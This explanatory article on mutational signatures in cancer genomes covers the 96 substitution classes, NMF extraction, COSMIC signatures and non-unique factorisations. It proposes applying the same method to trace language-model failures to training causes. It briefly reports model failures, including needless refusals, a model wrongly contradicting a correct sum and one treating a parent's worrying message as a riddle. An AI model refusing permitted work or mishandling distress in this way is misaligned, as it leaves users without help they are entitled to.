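# Mutational signatures and the attribution of AI model failures to their training causes

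## Mutations, model failures and the problem of inferring causes from patterns

A mutational signature is a pattern of DNA changes that recurs across many tumours. Cancer researchers extract these patterns from sequenced tumour genomes and try to match each one to a cause, such as tobacco smoke, ultraviolet light or a repair gene that has stopped working. The match can affect treatment. According to the Genomics Education Programme's *Mutational signatures*, an NHS guide for clinicians, tumours with a defect in one form of DNA repair are more sensitive to drugs called PARP inhibitors, and their mutations can reveal the defect. Matching is hard because several processes act on the same genome, often over decades, and researchers have to work back to them from the combined total of mutations.

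Developers of AI language models have a similar problem. A model goes through several rounds of training on many data sets, and in use it makes many kinds of errors. These errors aren't labelled with the data set or training step that caused them. If some kinds of errors become more or less frequent together across models, as some kinds of mutations do across tumours, the mathematics that separates mutational processes might also separate training causes. That depends on why the method works in tumours.

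### Somatic mutations, and why most are passengers

A somatic mutation is a change in DNA that arises in a body cell after conception. *Mutational Signatures* (2026), the field's main reference catalogue, from the Catalogue Of Somatic Mutations In Cancer (COSMIC), lists the sources: small errors in DNA replication, exposure to mutagens from inside or outside the body, enzymes that chemically alter DNA, and defective DNA repair. Healthy cells accumulate these mutations throughout life, so a cancer cell's genome carries the mutations accumulated by all its ancestor cells, back to the fertilised egg.

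A few of these mutations, called drivers, help the cell survive or multiply, and so help cause the cancer. The others, called passengers, give the cell no such advantage. *Pan-cancer analysis of whole genomes* (2020), a study of 2,658 tumours of 38 types, found an average of four or five drivers per tumour. *Functional and genetic determinants of mutation rate variability in regulatory elements* counted 24.7 million small mutations in 2,514 tumours from the same project, after excluding the most heavily mutated tumours. That is nearly 10,000 mutations per tumour, so very roughly one in two thousand is a driver.

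This imbalance makes signatures possible. Researchers see a driver in a tumour partly because the cell that carried it outgrew its neighbours, so drivers are a biased sample of the damage. If passengers neither helped nor harmed the cell, their proportions reflect whatever process made them. *Deciphering Signatures of Mutational Processes Operative in Human Cancer* (Alexandrov, Nik-Zainal and colleagues, 2013) therefore treats a tumour's mutations as an "archaeological record" of past processes.

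Biologists can measure how much selection has changed the record of mutations. They use a ratio called dN/dS, which compares the number of substitutions that change a gene's protein with the number that don't, corrected for how often each kind would arise by chance. Neutral mutations would give a ratio of 1. A ratio well below 1 means that selection has removed protein-changing mutations, and a ratio above 1 means that it has favoured them. Between the bacteria *E. coli* and *Salmonella* the average is about 0.06, so selection has removed at least 94% of such changes. *Universal Patterns of Selection in Cancer and Somatic Tissues* (Martincorena, Raine and colleagues, 2017) reports a ratio close to 1, or slightly above, across cancer types in 7,664 tumours, and estimates that the average tumour loses less than one coding substitution to negative selection.

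Not everyone accepts that negative selection is so weak. *Use of signals of positive and negative selection to distinguish cancer genes*, a review, cites later work that contradicts this, including a study that detected significant negative selection in 25 genes. *Most cancers carry a substantial deleterious load due to Hill-Robertson interference* argues instead that many passengers may be harmful, and that the ratio may sit near 1 because selection fails to remove them. Tumour cells divide without reshuffling their DNA, so a harmful mutation stays tied to any driver in the same cell and spreads with it. This second objection matters less for signatures than it might seem, because harmful mutations that selection failed to remove can still be counted. Selection would distort the record if it removed some classes of mutation much more than others across the whole genome, but effects in 25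 genes are far too local to do that.

### The 96 classes of single-base substitution

To compare tumours, researchers need a fixed list of mutation types to count. DNA has four bases, A, C, G and T, and each can change into any of the other three, which makes twelve substitutions. But DNA has two strands, with A always opposite T and C always opposite G, and sequencing a tumour does not reveal which strand was damaged. Researchers therefore name each substitution by the change on the strand that carries the C or T (the pyrimidine bases), as *The Mutagenic Impact of Environmental Exposures in Human Cells and Cancer* explains. A G that became T is recorded as C>A, because the C on the opposite strand became an A. This reduces the twelve substitutions to six: C>A, C>G, C>T, T>A, T>C and T>G.

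Mutational processes also have preferences about the bases next door, so the standard scheme records one neighbour on each side:

6 substitutions × 4 preceding bases × 4 following bases = 96 classes.

The folding applies to the neighbours as well. In an example from *Mutational processes in cancer preferentially affect binding of particular transcription factors*, AGC>ATC goes into the same class as GCT>GAT, which is the same mutation read on the other strand. A tumour's 96 counts make up its mutation spectrum. *Mutational Processes Molding the Genomes of 21 Breast Cancers* was an early study to use these classes.

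The standard 96 classes are a compromise between having enough mutations in each class and being able to tell processes apart. Counting two neighbours on each side would give 1,536 classes, and a tumour with 10,000 substitutions would average six or seven in each, against about a hundred under the standard scheme. With only six classes, different processes start to look alike. *Deciphering signatures of mutational processes from mutational catalogues of cancer genomes*, a thesis chapter on the theory, shows this with a simulated pair of signatures. It compares them by cosine similarity, which runs from 0 for patterns with no class in common to 1 for identical proportions. The pair scores 0.88 on six classes and 0.53 on 96, because one signature has changes at C only after an A, and the six classes don't record neighbouring bases. Every signature analysis depends on a classification fixed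 in advance, as *Identification and Validation of a Previously Missed Mutational Signature in Colorectal Cancer* points out, and two processes that differ only in a feature the classification ignores will look the same.

A signature is a set of 96 proportions, adding up to 1, that give the share of a process's substitutions falling in each class. SBS stands for single-base substitution, and SBS4 is number four in the catalogue. Other prefixes include DBS for changes to two adjacent bases and ID for small insertions and deletions. A letter at the end shows that later work split the original signature. *The repertoire of mutational signatures in human cancer* (Alexandrov, Kim and colleagues, 2020) divided SBS7, which it attributes to ultraviolet light, into SBS7a, SBS7b, SBS7c and SBS7d. The catalogue lists a signature's aetiology, meaning the cause to which researchers attribute it, separately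 from its number. For SBS4, COSMIC lists tobacco smoking, partly because the pattern resembles the one that tobacco carcinogens such as benzo[a]pyrene produce in experiments.

### The model M ≈ PE

In their 2013 paper Alexandrov and colleagues treat a tumour's spectrum as a sum. Each process contributes some number of mutations, spread over the classes in the proportions of its signature, and the contributions add up:

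$$m_{ig} \approx \sum_{n=1}^{N} p_{in}\, e_{ng}$$

Here $m_{ig}$ is the number of mutations of class $i$ in tumour $g$, $p_{in}$ is the share of signature $n$ that falls in class $i$, and $N$ is the number of signatures. The activity $e_{ng}$ is the number of mutations in tumour $g$ that signature $n$ accounts for. Many papers call this "exposure", which can be confused with exposure to a mutagen. For all tumours together, the equation becomes $M \approx PE$, where $M$ holds the counts, $P$ the signatures and $E$ the activities. The equation is approximate because sequencing errors and minor processes add noise.

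An invented example with three mutation classes, two signatures and two tumours shows the arithmetic. Signature A causes 1,000 mutations in tumour 1 and 100 in tumour 2, and signature B causes 200 in tumour 1 and 800 in tumour 2.

| Class | Signature A | Signature B | Tumour 1 | Tumour 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C>A | 0.7 | 0.1 | 700 + 20 = 720 | 70 + 80 = 150 |
| C>T | 0.2 | 0.6 | 200 + 120 = 320 | 20 + 480 = 500 |
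| T>C | 0.1 | 0.3 | 100 + 60 = 160 | 10 + 240 = 250 |
| Total | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1,200 | 900 |

The researcher has only the six sums on the right and tries to infer everything else from them. The researcher already assumes that a signature keeps the same proportions in every tumour, so that only its activity changes, and that contributions add but never cancel. Activity measures only the total number of mutations a process contributed, so a strong process that ran for one year and a weak one that ran for thirty can have the same activity.

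The causes of a tumour's mutations cannot be identified by looking at its spectrum alone. In a simulated example from the 2013 paper, three processes contribute 1,000, 1,500 and 750 mutations to one tumour, and noise adds 65. The spectrum of the resulting 3,315 mutations resembles none of the three signatures. Calculation cannot recover the signatures from one tumour either, because many different sets of signatures add up to the same spectrum. More tumours help because the processes are active to different degrees in each. Alexandrov and colleagues compare this to a party where several people talk at once and microphones stand around the room. Each microphone records a different mixture of voices, and the differences make it possible to separate the voices.

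Extraction estimates $P$ and $E$ together from the counts, usually with non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), a family of algorithms that searches for two tables without negative entries whose product is close to $M$. Refitting takes the signatures from a catalogue and estimates only the activities. With 100 tumours and ten signatures, extraction replaces 9,600 counts with 1,960 numbers, so a close fit compresses the data.

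### How a language model is made, and what counts as a failure

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Developers train it in stages, each starting from the network the previous stage produced. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, which gives it most of its knowledge. In supervised fine-tuning, it trains on chosen examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) groups the last two stages as post-training. Training in practice is more complicated. The largest model in the K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026) was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens in pretraining and about 1.9 trillion more in a "mid-training" phase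 of selected data. The team then trained five copies by reinforcement learning, each in its own domain, merged them into one model, and finished with supervised fine-tuning to fill the remaining gaps.

A failure is a response that departs from what the developer or the user intended. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) collects odd examples from well-known models. Asked "Is 5+8=13?", Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. When a parent told the larger Opus 4.5 that their son was locked in his room and his friend was crying, the model could treat the message as an amusing riddle. Contradicting a user and solving riddles are both useful in some contexts, and these responses are failures because the context was wrong. Someone therefore has to judge whether a response is a failure, whereas identifying a mutation from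 C to T requires no such judgment.

Murray and colleagues trace such behaviour to the way developers assemble post-training data from separate chunks, each with its own purpose. If the prompts in a coding data set happen to use unusually formal language, the model may learn to respond to formal language with code. That data set would be a training cause, meaning a data set, reward or training step whose removal or change would alter the failure. Sometimes developers can name a cause. The K2 Team reports that extensive training on long tasks made its small models prone to repetitive loops, and it added a short extra stage to correct this. The team had the data, the logs and the intermediate versions of every model. Outsiders seldom have any of these, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that public knowledge of how most advanced models are developed is limited.

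Working from the failures alone is therefore appealing. One would sort them into classes and count the failures in each class for every model, version or group of users. Each resulting set of counts would be a failure spectrum. A signature would be a fixed set of proportions over failure classes, and its activity would be the number of failures it accounts for in one model. The algebra used for mutational signatures would apply unchanged.

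### Three questions to keep apart

A few patterns describe the data well if the product $PE$ comes close to the counts. A few patterns fit tumour data well. In the whole genomes that Alexandrov and colleagues analysed in 2020, a single tumour most often had three signatures. A good fit shows that the counts have a simple structure, which is useful to know even if nobody can explain it.

Those patterns may not be the only ones that fit. The six counts in the invented example fit perfectly if each tumour's mutations all come from a single signature identical to that tumour's own spectrum. The quality of the fit therefore gives no reason to prefer the signatures that really produced the numbers. More samples, or knowledge from outside the table, can narrow the choice.

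A pattern may not have a single cause, even if researchers recover it every time. SBS5 appears across many cancers and in normal cells. COSMIC's *Mutational Signatures* (2023) links it to age, tobacco smoking and, in bladder cancer, faults in the repair gene ERCC2, but lists its aetiology as unknown. One cause can also produce several signatures. COSMIC's *Mutational Signatures* (2025) associates smoking with SBS92, DBS2 and ID3 as well as SBS4. *Mutational signatures associated with tobacco smoking in human cancer* (2016), an analysis of 5,243 cancers, found that smoking increases several signatures but attributed only one to DNA damage by tobacco carcinogens. Others probably come from the cell's own enzymes, which smoking activates indirectly. Some signatures have no biological cause and come from errors in sequencing or analysis.

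Fit, uniqueness and cause need different evidence. The counts are enough to assess the fit. Uniqueness has to be tested with mathematics and with simulations in which the right answer is known. Establishing a cause requires evidence from outside the counts, such as an experiment with the suspected mutagen. For a language model, the nearest equivalent is ablation, which means retraining with one suspected cause removed or changed to see whether the failure changes too. Suppose needless refusals and needless contradictions rise and fall together across a developer's models. One data set may have caused both, or each may come from a different data set that the developer has always used in the same proportion to the other. Both histories would produce the same table of counts, so collecting more counts of the same kind would not distinguish them.

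## What catalogues of tumour genomes show

Researchers were matching mutation patterns to causes before anyone could sequence a whole tumour. They mostly studied one gene, *TP53*, and pooled a single mutation from each tumour. According to *Mutational Processes Molding the Genomes of 21 Breast Cancers*, these data showed that C>A changes predominate in smokers' lung cancers and that C>T changes are common in skin cancers linked to ultraviolet light. But pooling gives only an average over all the processes at work, and most *TP53* mutations in tumours are drivers, so selection biases the pattern. Sequencing a whole genome gives hundreds to tens of thousands of mutations from one tumour, nearly all of them passengers, which is enough for extraction to look for several processes in the same tumour.

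### Extracting signatures from a table of counts

Extraction uses the count table $M$, which has a row for each of the 96 classes and a column for each tumour. A program starts with initial values for the signatures $P$ and activities $E$, measures how far the product $PE$ is from the counts, and adjusts both to reduce the difference.

That requires a measure of distance, and the Poisson distribution supplies one. It describes how a count varies by chance when many independent events could each occur with a small probability, which is roughly the situation of mutations in a genome. Write $\lambda_{ig} = \sum_n p_{in}e_{ng}$ for the number of mutations that the model predicts for class $i$ in tumour $g$. The probability of observing $m$ mutations when the model predicts $\lambda$ is $\exp(-\lambda)\,\lambda^m/m!$. Multiplying these probabilities over the whole table gives the likelihood $L$,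 and its logarithm is

$$\log L = \sum_{i,g}\left(m_{ig}\log\lambda_{ig} - \lambda_{ig} - \log m_{ig}!\right).$$

Many programs minimise a different quantity, the generalised Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D = \sum_{i,g}\left(m_{ig}\log\frac{m_{ig}}{\lambda_{ig}} - m_{ig} + \lambda_{ig}\right).$$

$D$ is zero when every prediction equals its count, and positive otherwise. If we add the formulas for $D$ and $\log L$, every term containing $\lambda$ cancels, leaving a sum that depends only on the fixed counts. Any change to $P$ and $E$ that lowers $D$ therefore raises $\log L$ by the same amount, so minimising the divergence is equivalent to maximising the Poisson likelihood.

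The older alternative is squared error, which adds up $(m_{ig}-\lambda_{ig})^2$. It treats a miss of 20 mutations the same whether the model predicted 30 or 3,000. Under the Poisson model, the typical chance deviation is the square root of the prediction, about 5 for a prediction of 30 and 55 for 3,000, so a miss of 20 is strong evidence against the model only when it predicted 30. Alexandrov and colleagues minimised squared error in their 2013 methods paper and used the divergence in SigProfiler, the main program behind their 2020 catalogue.

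To find the minimum, programs commonly use the multiplicative updates of Daniel Lee and Sebastian Seung. They fill $P$ and $E$ with random positive numbers and then apply two rules in turn, recalculating $\lambda$ each time:

$$e_{ng} \leftarrow e_{ng}\,\frac{\sum_i p_{in}\,m_{ig}/\lambda_{ig}}{\sum_i p_{in}}, \qquad p_{in} \leftarrow p_{in}\,\frac{\sum_g e_{ng}\,m_{ig}/\lambda_{ig}}{\sum_g e_{ng}}.$$

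The ratio $m/\lambda$ is above 1 in mutation classes where the model predicts too few mutations, so signatures concentrated in those classes grow and the others shrink. No entry can become negative, because each step multiplies a positive number by a number that is zero or more.

Tumour 1 in the invented example has 720 C>A, 320 C>T and 160 T>C mutations. Suppose the program has the right signatures, A (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and B (0.1, 0.6, 0.3), and starts with an estimate that each contributed 600 mutations. It then predicts counts of 480, 480 and 240, so the ratios of observed to predicted counts are 1.5, 0.67 and 0.67. The update multiplies A's activity by 0.7 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 0.67 + 0.1 × 0.67 = 1.25, and B's by 0.75, which gives 750 and 450. Another step gives about 835 and 365, and further steps approach the true values of 1,000 and 200. In a real extraction, the program doesn't have the right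 signatures, so it must update them too, using all the tumours.

### Repeated runs and the choice of rank

Neither update can make the fit worse, but the updates can stop before they reach the best fit. Different random starts may therefore give different answers, and chance also affects the mutation counts. Alexandrov and colleagues' 2013 method handles both problems by repeating the analysis many times. The program first drops the rarest mutation classes, which together hold at most 1% of the mutations. Before each run, it uses bootstrap resampling to draw a new set of mutations for every tumour. The total stays the same, and the probability of drawing each class is its observed share of that tumour's mutations. A pattern that depends on a few chance mutations will change from one draw to the next. The program then runs the updates from a new random start until 10,000 steps pass without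 change or it reaches a million steps. Most analyses needed 400 to 500 runs.

Extracting ten signatures in each of 500 runs gives 5,000 candidates. A clustering algorithm sorts them into ten groups. The average of each group becomes a signature, and the spread within the group gives its error bars. Degasperi, Amarante and colleagues (2020), in *A practical framework and online tool for mutational signature analyses*, also discarded runs that ended with a poor fit and required the signatures from any one run to go into different groups. In their simulations, only the combination of these two steps with the divergence found the correct number of signatures.

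The silhouette width measures how tight the groups are. If a candidate's average distance to the other members of its own group is $a$, and to the nearest other group is $b$, its silhouette width is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$. Values near 1 mean the runs keep finding the same signature, and values near 0 mean the groups overlap.

The analyst must set the number of signatures, called the rank, which is usually unknown. Fit alone cannot determine it, because an extra signature can always fit the counts at least as well. Alexandrov and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure for each possible rank and choose one at which the signatures are stable and the error is low. This choice can change the result. The 2012 study of 21 breast cancers extracted five signatures, called A to E, but the same group's 2013 procedure extracted four from the same tumours. Signature C had mostly merged into the similar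 Signature D, because 21 genomes were too few to separate the two reliably under the stricter 2013 rules.

Stability is also limited evidence. If a program finds the same pattern in 500 runs, the pattern doesn't depend on the random start or on sampling noise, but other solutions may fit the data equally well.

### Cosine similarity and refitting

Analysts use cosine similarity to group candidates, to match new signatures to old ones, and to check how well a model reproduces a tumour's spectrum:

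$$\text{sim}(A,B) = \frac{\sum_i A_iB_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i A_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i B_i^2}}.$$

For the two invented signatures, the top of the fraction is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.22. The bottom is √0.54 × √0.46 ≈ 0.50, so the similarity is 0.44. Real signatures can be much more similar. In COSMIC's second version, signatures 5 and 16 had a similarity of 0.90, so it was hard to tell which one was present in a tumour. With more data, Alexandrov and colleagues reduced that similarity to 0.65 in 2020, and the median over all pairs of signatures fell from 0.238 to 0.098.

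A high similarity can be misleading, though. Tumour 1's spectrum has a similarity of 0.99 to signature A alone, even though B caused 200 of its 1,200 mutations. The largest classes dominate the calculation, so a second process that adds little to them hardly changes the score. In the 2020 catalogue, the median similarity between a tumour's spectrum and its reconstruction was 0.97, which is a good fit but still allows substantial errors in the number of mutations assigned to each signature.

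Refitting is simpler than extraction because the signatures are already known. Non-negative least squares finds the activities that minimise the squared error for one tumour, with no activity allowed below zero. A third invented tumour has 800 C>A, 150 C>T and 50 T>C mutations. Ordinary least squares would assign 1,165 mutations to A and −155 to B, but a mutation count can't be negative. With the constraint, B gets 0 and A gets about 1,102. That is more than the tumour's 1,000 mutations because minimising squared error, unlike minimising the divergence, doesn't force the totals to agree.

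Many combinations of the dozens of known signatures can approximate the same spectrum. Alexandrov and colleagues warn that reconstructions often include "small and/or biologically implausible contributions from many signatures", so programs need a rule for leaving signatures out. Degasperi and colleagues fit 100 resampled copies of each tumour and drop any signature that doesn't reliably account for more than 5% of the mutations. They leave the mutations from dropped signatures unassigned, which seems better than forcing each one into another signature. A rule like this will also miss real processes that were only weakly active.

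The reference signatures may be slightly wrong for a given tissue. Degasperi and colleagues extracted signatures separately from 21 organs, in 3,107 whole genomes, and found that some, such as those of failed mismatch repair (the system that corrects DNA copying errors), varied considerably between organs. They repeated the extraction in 3,096 metastatic cancers. For 14 of 15 organs, the new signatures most resembled those from the same organ in the first set, though the match was statistically clear for only eight. This counts against the assumption that a signature has exactly the same proportions of mutation types in every tissue. The variation could reflect real differences between tissues, or it could arise because two processes usually occur together in some organs and the program merges them. In either case, fitting an average signature to every tissue can attribute mutations to the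 wrong signature.

### The probability that one mutation came from one signature

Activities describe whole tumours. Doctors and biologists may also want to know what caused one particular mutation, for example a driver, and Bayes' rule gives a probability. Before looking at the mutation's class, the chance that it came from signature $n$ is that signature's share of the tumour's mutations. The class then changes the odds according to how often each signature produces it:

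$$\Pr(n \mid i, g) = \frac{p_{in}\,e_{ng}}{\sum_k p_{ik}\,e_{kg}}.$$

In tumour 1, signature A caused 1,000 of the 1,200 mutations, so the starting probability is 83%. Suppose the mutation is C>A, a class that makes up 70% of A's mutations and 10% of B's. The probability rises to

$$\frac{0.7 \times 1{,}000}{0.7 \times 1{,}000 + 0.1 \times 200} = \frac{700}{720} \approx 97\%.$$

For a C>T mutation in the same tumour, the probability that A caused it is 200/320, or about 63%, so attributing every C>T mutation there to A would be wrong more than a third of the time. In tumour 2, where B was much more active, the probability that A caused a C>A mutation is only 70/150, or 47%, so the same DNA change can have a different likely cause in another patient.

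The update rule for activities makes this calculation repeatedly, dividing each class's mutations among the signatures according to these probabilities and adding up each signature's share. Alexandrov and colleagues published such probabilities for every class in every tumour they analysed. The probabilities are only as accurate as the signatures and activities used to calculate them. They also apply to a class rather than to a particular mutation, so two C>T changes with the same neighbours get the same probability wherever they occur in the genome. Driver mutations pose a further problem, because selection may have favoured one change over others that the same process made more often.

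### From 21 breast cancers to 23,829 samples

The 2012 study analysed 183,916 substitutions from 21 breast cancers. Nine of the patients had inherited a faulty copy of *BRCA1* or *BRCA2*, genes that cells need to repair broken DNA accurately. When the researchers grouped the tumours by their signature activities, all nine of these patients' tumours clustered together, mainly because they had a lot of Signature D and little of Signature A. The researchers had extracted the signatures from the mutation counts alone, so the clustering was early evidence that signatures reflect real biology.

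Alexandrov, Nik-Zainal and colleagues (2013), in *Signatures of mutational processes in human cancer*, extended the method to 7,042 cancers of 30 types, with nearly five million mutations. Only 507 were whole genomes. The rest were exomes, the protein-coding parts that make up about 1% of the genome. The researchers extracted signatures from each cancer type separately and merged similar ones, leaving 27. To validate a signature, they looked for a tumour in which it dominated, then resequenced that tumour's mutations or inspected the raw data by eye. Twenty-one signatures passed. This procedure shows that the mutations exist, but not that a single process made them.

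The 2020 catalogue by Alexandrov and colleagues covers 23,829 samples (4,645 whole genomes and 19,184 exomes), with about ten times as many mutations as any earlier study. They extracted 67 single-base signatures and judged 49 likely to be biological. They also found 11 signatures of doublet changes and 17 of small insertions and deletions.

The other 18 single-base signatures may be artefacts of sequencing or analysis. The 2012 study had already found one such artefact, a signature of T>G changes after a G. It disappeared when the researchers checked the mutations with a different sequencing technology, and they concluded that the original technology had misread Ts that follow a run of Gs. COSMIC's *Human Cancer Signatures* lists possible artefacts under a separate heading, where analysts can compare them with suspicious patterns in new data.

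For the 2020 catalogue, the researchers ran a second program, SignatureAnalyzer, alongside SigProfiler. With SigProfiler, people choose the rank after inspecting stability and fit. SignatureAnalyzer is a Bayesian version of NMF that penalises unnecessary signatures, so the rank comes out of the calculation. The two programs gave these numbers of single-base signatures for the 2,780 whole genomes at the core of the project:

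| Tumours | Share of tumours | Share of mutations | SigProfiler | SignatureAnalyzer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low mutation burden | 94.4% | 47% | 31 | 35 |
| Hypermutated (additional signatures) | 5.6% | 53% | 13 | 25 |

SigProfiler and SignatureAnalyzer gave similar results for ordinary tumours but very different results for hypermutated ones, which have extreme numbers of mutations. A few hypermutated tumours can dominate a fit, and their signatures can then "bleed" into the results for tumours that never had the underlying process. SignatureAnalyzer therefore handled hypermutated tumours in a separate step. The programs' results also differed for flat signatures, which are spread thinly over most mutation classes. SBS40, for example, is flat and resembles SBS5, so Alexandrov and colleagues call the extent of its contribution uncertain. Some of the differences between the programs' results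 may come from the inputs, since SignatureAnalyzer used 1,536 substitution classes and SigProfiler mainly used 96.

Both programs did well on simulated tumours, and their errors usually came from choosing the wrong number of signatures. Alexandrov and colleagues concluded that extraction is "not a purely algorithmic process" and used experiments, knowledge of DNA repair and their own judgment to choose the final list. The paper mainly presents SigProfiler's results, for brevity and for continuity with COSMIC's earlier version, and most of COSMIC's single-base signatures come from that program. There is no evidence in that continuity, though sensible for a reference work, that 44 signatures is closer to the truth than 60.

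### How researchers made the first attributions

The attribution of SBS4 to tobacco rests on chemistry and patient history. Several chemicals in tobacco smoke attach to guanine, the base G, and cause G>T changes (C>A in the standard scheme). Cells repair this bulky damage faster on the strand they read when they use a gene, so damaged Gs should remain more often on the other strand. In a 2013 survey, Alexandrov and colleagues found this imbalance in SBS4, then called Signature 4. The signature appeared mostly in cancers that smoking is known to cause, and tumours from patients with a smoking history had more of it (P = 1.1 × 10⁻⁷).

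Patient history alone would have been ambiguous about the cause, because Signature 5 also increased with smoking in lung cancer, though less clearly (P = 8.0 × 10⁻³). Signature 5 also appeared in nine other cancer types, most with no strong link to tobacco, and Alexandrov and colleagues left its cause open.

Even the attribution of SBS4 to tobacco is broad. In their 2013 methods paper, Alexandrov and colleagues note that about 60 chemicals in smoke damage DNA, and that each may have its own signature. If all the patients in a group smoked the same brand, they would have inhaled the chemicals in the same proportions, and extraction would return one combined signature. Separating the chemicals' signatures would require smokers of brands with different mixtures, and probably thousands of tumours.

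Some later results also assume that tobacco causes SBS4, so they can't support that attribution. When SignatureAnalyzer assigned activities for the 2020 catalogue, the researchers allowed SBS4 only in lung and head-and-neck cancers to keep the results plausible, although the 2013 survey had also found it in liver cancer. The signature's absence from other organs in SignatureAnalyzer's results is due to this rule, so it isn't evidence about tobacco.

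The chemistry behind SBS7 is especially specific. Ultraviolet light fuses neighbouring pyrimidines (C or T) on the same strand, and a cell copying past the damage tends to put an A opposite a damaged C, which produces C>T. The signature has C>T changes next to another pyrimidine, shows the expected imbalance between strands, and appears mainly in melanoma. Melanomas with SBS7a and SBS7b also have many CC to TT changes, which ultraviolet light is known to cause. The attribution to ultraviolet light is based on this chemistry and the type of cancer, rather than on records of each patient's sun exposure.

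SBS1 consists mainly of C>T changes where the C comes before a G. Cells often attach a methyl group to a C in that position, and a methylated C can spontaneously lose an amine group and become a T. The 2012 study found that the odds of this change were about ten times higher in regions where most of these Cs are methylated than in regions where most are not. If the process runs at a steady rate throughout life, older patients should have more of these mutations, and the 2013 survey found that their number correlated strongly with age at diagnosis in most cancer types.

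A correlation with age is, on its own, a poor guide to a signature's cause, because mutations from any lasting exposure accumulate. Signature 7 also increased with age in melanoma. Signature 4 increased with age in thyroid cancer and one form of kidney cancer, but Alexandrov and colleagues suspected an extraction error. Those tumours had so few mutations that the program did not separate out Signature 1, and its mutations had probably been assigned to Signature 4. Without that explanation, the correlation could be misread as evidence that tobacco damage builds up steadily in the thyroid.

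Chemistry and patient history make these three attributions convincing, and laboratory exposures can test them directly. Many other signatures had neither kind of support, and the 2013 survey proposes a likely origin for only ten of its 21.

### COSMIC today

The current release of COSMIC's signature catalogue, version 3.6 from May 2026, covers six kinds of change, including gains and losses of large stretches of DNA and substitutions in RNA. Version 3.1, released in June 2020, had 54 single-base signatures. COSMIC (2021) announced six more the following March, for a total of 107 reference signatures.

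COSMIC's overview of version 3.6 gives neither the total number of signatures nor the share with no known aetiology. That share would be hard to tie to a particular release because COSMIC doesn't version its aetiologies (Rozen Lab, 2026). The Rozen Lab, which distributes COSMIC's signatures as a software package, has stopped updating its own copy of the aetiologies.

One recent addition, provisionally named SBS111, was found in colorectal cancer, which researchers had already studied heavily. According to AZoLifeSciences' *Study Reveals Hidden Mutational Process in Colorectal Cancer* (2026), its timing, position in the genome and recurrence in independent groups of patients indicate a distinct process rather than a mixture of known signatures, but its molecular origin is still unknown.

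## When a decomposition has more than one solution

Anyone who finds a new signature, such as SBS111, has to decide whether it comes from a single process or a blend of several. This can't always be decided from the counts, because a pure signature and a blend can fit the same table equally well if the activities change to compensate. Noise makes the decision harder, but the problem would remain even if every count were exact.

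Chemists encountered the problem of multiple solutions first. They use the same kind of factorisation to identify the substances in a set of mixtures, and in 1971 Lawton and Sylvestre calculated the range of possible solutions for two substances. Laursen and Hobolth (2021), in *A sampling algorithm to compute the set of feasible solutions*, complain that cancer genomics in particular has ignored the problem.

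### Different tables with the same product

Suppose a program has found signatures $P$ and activities $E$ for $N$ processes. Let $A$ be any $N \times N$ table that has an inverse $A^{-1}$, so that multiplying by one and then the other changes nothing. Then

$$(PA)(A^{-1}E) = P(AA^{-1})E = PE.$$

The new signatures $PA$ and the new activities $A^{-1}E$ predict the same counts as the old ones. Squared error, the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the Poisson likelihood depend on the signatures and activities only through those predictions, so each has the same value for both pairs. The new pair is a valid solution if neither table has a negative entry.

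Some choices of $A$ are harmless because they only reorder the signatures or rescale them, for example by doubling a signature and halving its activities. Analysts remove the scaling by making every signature add up to 1, which forces each column of $A$ to add up to 1, and they match the order of signatures between solutions by cosine similarity. Mathematicians call a factorisation unique if reordering and rescaling are the only changes possible. Otherwise, the valid pairs make up the set of feasible solutions.

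### The range for two signatures

With two signatures, a short calculation gives the whole range. Keep the second signature $P_2$ as it is, and replace the first with a blend:

$$\tilde P_1 = (1-\lambda)P_1 + \lambda P_2.$$

A positive $\lambda$ mixes some of $P_2$ into $P_1$, and a negative $\lambda$ takes some out. To keep the predictions the same, the activities in each tumour $g$ must become

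$$\tilde e_{1g} = \frac{e_{1g}}{1-\lambda}, \qquad \tilde e_{2g} = e_{2g} - \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\,e_{1g}.$$

The second formula subtracts exactly the amount of $P_2$ that the blended signature now brings with it.

Two things limit $\lambda$, apart from the requirement that it stay below 1. If $\lambda$ is too negative, the blend runs out of some class of mutation that is commoner in $P_2$ than in $P_1$, and its share there drops below zero. If $\lambda$ is too large, $\tilde e_{2g}$ drops below zero in some tumour. Solving for the points where this happens gives

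$$\max_{i:\,p_{i2}>p_{i1}} \frac{-p_{i1}}{p_{i2}-p_{i1}} \;\le\; \lambda \;\le\; \min_g \frac{e_{2g}}{e_{1g}+e_{2g}}.$$

So a single class sets the lower limit, and the single tumour where process two has the smallest share sets the upper limit.

### A worked example

Suppose three tumours have 100 mutations each, and each mutation belongs to one of three classes. The true signatures are $P_1 = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$ and $P_2 = (0.1, 0.3, 0.6)$. Process one caused 80, 50 and 20 mutations in the three tumours, and process two caused 20, 50 and 80.

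| Class | $P_1$ | $P_2$ | Tumour 1 | Tumour 2 | Tumour 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C>A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 48 + 2 = 50 | 30 + 5 = 35 | 12 + 8 = 20 |
| C>T | 0.3 | 0.3 | 24 + 6 = 30 | 15 + 15 = 30 | 6 + 24 = 30 |
| T>C | 0.1 | 0.6 | 8 + 12 = 20 | 5 + 30 = 35 | 2 + 48 = 50 |

Only T>C is commoner in $P_2$ than in $P_1$, so the lower limit for $\lambda$ is −0.1/(0.6 − 0.1) = −0.2. Process two has its smallest share in tumour 1, so the upper limit is 20/(80 + 20) = 0.2. The two extremes and the truth look like this:

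| | $\lambda = -0.2$ | $\lambda = 0$ (truth) | $\lambda = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature 1 | (0.7, 0.3, 0) | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) |
| Signature 1's activities | 66.7, 41.7, 16.7 | 80, 50, 20 | 100, 62.5, 25 |
| Signature 2's activities | 33.3, 58.3, 83.3 | 20, 50, 80 | 0, 37.5, 75 |

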